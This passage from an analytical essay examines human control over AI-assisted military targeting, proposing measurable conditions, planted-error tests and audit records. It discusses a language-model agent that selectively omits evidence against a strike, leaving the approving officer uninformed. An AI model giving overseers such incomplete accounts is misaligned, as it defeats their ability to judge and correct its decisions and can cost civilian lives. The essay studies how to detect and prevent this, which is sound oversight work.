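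Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that humans can keep control at all in some uses of AI. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to consult, finds a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and names a truck. If it has a record of tree shade changing how a vehicle's colour appeared, it may accept a lower confidence score. Older software also filtered data, but people had to specify in advance what its goals were and when it should ask for help. The agent instead takes the initiative and interprets what the commander meant.

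Davidovic proposes as a modest minimum that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a target was struck. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the innocent man is in court mainly because of what the police officer left out. An officer who approves a strike based on an agent's selection of information is in the same position, and Davidovic calls a final sign-off in such cases "little more than window-dressing".

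She also argues that the intentions of the people who designed and tested the agent before a war may no longer explain the result once the agent has broken a commander's goal into smaller goals and changed them several times. People would need another AI tool to supervise it in real time, she adds, because it handles so much data.

Davidovic's argument is very strong where nobody can inspect what an agent left out, but weaker where the agent's searches leave a record that a person can check. Just as a prosecutor can demand the full police file, a commander can require an analyst to open the raw video before any target goes forward. Davidovic recommends fixed elements that no language model interprets, and this rule could be one of them. She considers a ban unrealistic and would rely less on human approval and more on testing and other safeguards. In April 2026 she could find no public evidence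 that Lattice, the arms company Anduril's command software, used a language-model agent. But the Pentagon had already set out its plans for Agent Network in its AI strategy that January.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Since 2021 it has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the rest, including where and for how long they may operate. It holds that decision-support software should aid human judgment without replacing it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be far easier to verify than a standard of good judgment, but it would not cover Lavender, because a person approved each target.

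### Six conditions that a military can check

All of these views, except perhaps Davidovic's, require a fact such as the clinic to reach somebody who can act on it. Whether it does depends on conditions that a headquarters can measure.

| Condition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| The officer sees the age and origin of the evidence | Days since the last observation of the target; share of claims that link to a source |
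| She has enough time | Time from opening a file to deciding, by type of target |
| She knows what the software does not check | Score on a short test about the software |
| At least one source is independent | Share of sampled nominations with sources of separate origin |
| She can refuse without penalty | Share of refusals that superiors overturn; answers to an anonymous survey |
| A record allows others to reconstruct the decision | Share of sampled decisions that an outside team can reconstruct |

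**Age and origin.** The date that matters is when a person or sensor last observed the target, but a database may instead show when a clerk last edited the entry. If a clerk had corrected a spelling in the Minab record in 2025, the entry could have looked new even though its description of the building was at least nine years out of date.

The median age of evidence can hide dangerously old entries. If sensors observed 950 of 1,000 targets within the past week and the other 50 were last seen ten years ago, the median is less than a week. A headquarters should report the age of its oldest evidence and set a maximum age after which staff have to look again. The limit might be a month for a bunker and a few minutes for a missile launcher. It makes somebody responsible for getting a new image, though the image is only useful if someone examines it. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 remarks were in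 an unconnected system, so a link from the entry to everything known about the site would have mattered as much as the date.

Maven's records could show how long each file was open. That is the most time an officer could have spent reading it, since she may have been on the telephone or waiting for a slow connection for part of it. To judge whether that was long enough, a command could run an exercise to measure how long careful reviewers need to find errors that the organisers already know about. If they need eight minutes for a building in a city and the median wartime file is open for 90 seconds, most wartime reviews are probably missing the kinds of errors that reviewers found in the exercise.

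Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that meaningful human control requires "robustly understanding a system's operating boundaries" through development, testing and training. A command can test whether its staff know what the software does not check, for example by asking them to mark as true or false ten statements such as "the software compares each site with recent satellite images". Some of the Centcom staff who handled targets like Minab would apparently have got a question about old records wrong. The test takes a few minutes, and the command should repeat it whenever the software changes. The approval screen could also list the checks that nobody has done for each target.

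An auditor has to trace each document behind a target nomination back to the original observation to check that the sources are independent. Andrew Moore's warning about a suspicious house with 15,000 supporting items shows why counting documents is not enough. Suppose 45 of 50 sampled nominations cite at least two sources, but in 15 of those the sources all go back to one informant. Then only 60 percent of the nominations have independent support, although 90 percent cite multiple sources. An officer may reasonably approve an urgent target on a single source, for example to stop a launcher from firing, but she needs to know that she is relying on only one.

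Officers must be able to refuse a strike without penalty. This condition is the hardest to measure because pressure to approve seldom comes as punishment. An officer may notice that colleagues who approve more targets get better postings. Hehir describes military interfaces that resemble video games, some of which set high quotas for hits and award points that earn a battalion more weapons. In a unit with such a scheme, an officer who refuses a doubtful target gives up points toward weapons for her battalion.

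A command can count how often superiors overturn officers' refusals and how often they grant requests for another image. A superior may have good reason to overturn a refusal, such as information the officer lacks, but should have to write that reason down. Anonymous surveys can show whether officers expect trouble if they refuse, which affects their decisions even if they are wrong.

### A strike that nobody could reconstruct

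The last condition is keeping records of AI use, which were lacking in an American case from 2024. Hehir writes that after reports that AI-assisted strikes had killed civilians in Iraq that year, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. There was reason to ask, because Central Command's chief technology officer had told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

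If the department's answer was accurate, the department could not trace the strike in even the most basic sense. It could not find out whether a model had mislabelled something, correct the model, warn other units that used it or clear the software of blame. The answer is not evidence that AI caused the deaths. Hehir covers the exchange in one sentence, and she works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

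A useful record would include:

- the version of the software and the thresholds in use
- the original images and reports, with their dates
- the options that the screen showed and the ones that the software removed
- what the officer opened, what she decided, when and why

The model version matters because developers revise these tools often. A model that labelled a truck in February may no longer exist in June, so investigators who run the current version on the same data could get a different label and draw the wrong conclusion.

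After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, a review could establish what the analysts saw and what they assumed. Dan Summers argues in War on the Rocks that militaries learn from such reviews, and that they can't do so when software nominates targets by a route nobody can follow. A command could test its records in advance by picking ten decisions at random from the previous month and giving an outside team two days to establish who proposed each target, what the software contributed and what the officer saw. If the team could answer for only four of the ten, the command would know its records were inadequate before a disaster occurred. The Senate's draft defence bill would require some records of this kind, though it may not cover Maven.

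### Why a low refusal rate proves little

When reviewers refuse very few targets, it could mean that almost all the targets are valid or that the reviewers are not checking them. A military may still cite the low refusal rate to show that its system works.

Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets and reviewers refuse ten, all of them rightly. The refusal rate is 1 percent in each of these cases:

| Case | Wrong targets nominated | Share caught | Wrong targets refused | Wrong targets approved |
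|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive reviewers | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Fairly accurate software, distracted reviewers | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Inaccurate software, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

If reviewers never refuse a valid target, the relationship is:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \text{share wrong} \times \text{share caught}$$

The headquarters knows only the number on the left. Infinitely many combinations of the two numbers on the right would produce it, so the headquarters has to measure one of them separately. It could investigate a sample of approved targets to estimate the share that are wrong, but this is slow, and after a strike the evidence may be under rubble.

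Planting errors makes it easier to measure the share that reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A targeting headquarters could similarly add false target nominations to the queue and count how many its reviewers reject.

Suppose a military plants 100 false targets among 1,000 real nominations, and reviewers catch 20 of the false targets and refuse 10 of the real nominations. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 10 are about a fifth of the wrong nominations. About 50 of the real nominations were therefore wrong, and reviewers approved about 40 of them. The refusal rate alone could not have shown this.

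The estimate is rough. With 20 of 100 planted errors caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 13 to 29 percent, which would mean between about 35 and 75 wrong targets. If the headquarters had planted only ten errors and reviewers had caught two, the range would be about 20 to 175 wrong targets, which is too wide to be much use. However, reviewing 100 planted errors at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours.

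### Making planted errors safe and realistic

A false target planted to test reviewers must never reach a weapon. The software would have to withdraw it as soon as a reviewer approves it, before any order can go out, and somebody outside the review team would have to keep a list of the planted targets. Giving them coordinates on an empty training range would add protection, but reviewers would soon recognise the place. A cautious command could start by planting targets in exercises, where a mistake is harmless, and accept that people are more careful when they suspect a test.

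The errors also have to resemble real ones. A school bus labelled "launcher" would be so easy to catch that it would make the reviewers look better than they are. Better examples would be a fuel tanker in a blurred image, a building whose record is ten years old, and a target with five reports from one informant. The headquarters should report a separate catch rate for each type of error, because an overall rate could hide that reviewers catch, say, 80 percent of the mislabelled vehicles but only 5 percent of the valid targets with an unlisted clinic upstairs. In experiments, errors of omission, such as missing the clinic, have been the hardest to reduce.

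Planted errors can also test the software that selects the evidence, which is Davidovic's main worry. Testers could add evidence against a strike to the raw data, such as a lease that shows a clinic in the workshop, and check whether the agent passes it on to the officer. If the agent usually leaves such documents out, the officer can't make up for it by reviewing the remaining evidence more carefully.

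Planting errors in the review queue shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that testers have thought of, and the next serious mistake may be of a new kind. The queue also needs some targets that testers have confirmed as valid, because an officer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the false ones. Planted errors may also make reviewers better, since people seem to check less when a machine is constantly right. Nobody has published a trial of this method in a real targeting headquarters, so the benefit is only probable.

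### Who would do the measuring

A commander judged by the catch rate could warn his reviewers that a test is coming, so someone outside his command should run it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is the natural candidate. GAO describes the division's job as building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also removing policy barriers to adoption.

The division can do little of this because it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO also found that the council through which the division coordinates responsible AI work with the rest of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. Four of the organisations GAO surveyed had problems during that gap that more collaboration could have helped solve. The division's parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. It reported directly to the deputy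 defense secretary until August 2025 and now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering.

The department has also changed what it means by responsible AI. GAO reports that under the January 2026 AI strategy, the term means using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. The strategy also calls for metrics for what new AI capabilities contribute to the mission. One could be the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, since mistakenly bombing a school, for example, does not advance the mission, but the number of targets processed per hour is easier to measure.

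Besides addressing the staff shortage, GAO wanted the department to define the council's duties and how often it must meet. The Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Filling seven posts would not provide enough people to test every targeting headquarters, but it might provide enough to write a common test and check how commands use it.

Congress could ask for the results. On 16 September 2026, the day before a UN mission published its finding on Minab, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot advance legislation. Witnesses told legislators that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing also warned that AI targeting may move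 faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Members of Congress with more influence over the Pentagon have also raised concerns. In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies seemed to be putting faster adoption ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reports. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. It would be most useful for legislators to ask for figures, such as the median review time for buildings in cities or the age of the oldest evidence behind an approved target. An official can truthfully say that a human approves every strike even if reviews are rushed or evidence is old, but such figures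 would help reveal those problems.

### Software that argues against a strike

Summers thinks AI could improve oversight as well as strain it. In War on the Rocks, he proposes a "live red team", software that would continuously challenge proposed targets on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could also find precedents, point out what might offend an ally and explain to the commander what the expected civilian harm would mean. In the workshop example, it might search for reasons not to strike the building and find an advertisement for the new clinic. After Minab, Palantir added a modest version of this to Maven, which checks the intelligence behind a target for contradictions.

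Software can look for contrary evidence on every target, including the 900th of the day, when a human reviewer is exhausted. Summers also thinks commanders have good reason to want it, because they risk their careers, and possibly prison, if they get a strike wrong.

The main objection to a challenger is that officers may trust it too much and take the absence of a warning to mean that a target is safe to strike. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and an officer working alone catches 40 percent of them, so 30 get through. A good challenger flags 30 of the 50, and she stops 24 of those. Even if she no longer examines unflagged targets and misses the other 20 errors, only 26 wrong targets get through. But if the challenger uses the same outdated database as the software that made the nominations, it might flag only ten. If she stops eight of those and doesn't examine the rest, she approves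 42 wrong targets, 12 more than she would have without the challenger.

If she had kept checking the unflagged targets as carefully as before, the weak challenger would also have reduced the total to 26. The danger therefore comes mostly from treating the absence of a warning as approval. Davidovic identifies a related problem. People who supervise one AI agent through another judge whether the agents perform as expected, which is a different question from whether the workshop is a lawful target.

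Summers acknowledges much of this. He mentions automation bias, the difficulty of following an AI system's reasoning, and the "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander sees. Questioning the software can also use up the time it saves. He treats these as problems the design must solve, and expects governments will have to trust the technology more than they are comfortable with today.

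That last step should depend on evidence. A challenger would be safer if it used different data than the nominating software uses, showed the document behind each objection and never displayed a message that a target had passed. A command could test whether the challenger helps by giving the same planted errors to two groups of reviewers, one with it and one without, and comparing how many wrong targets each group approves.
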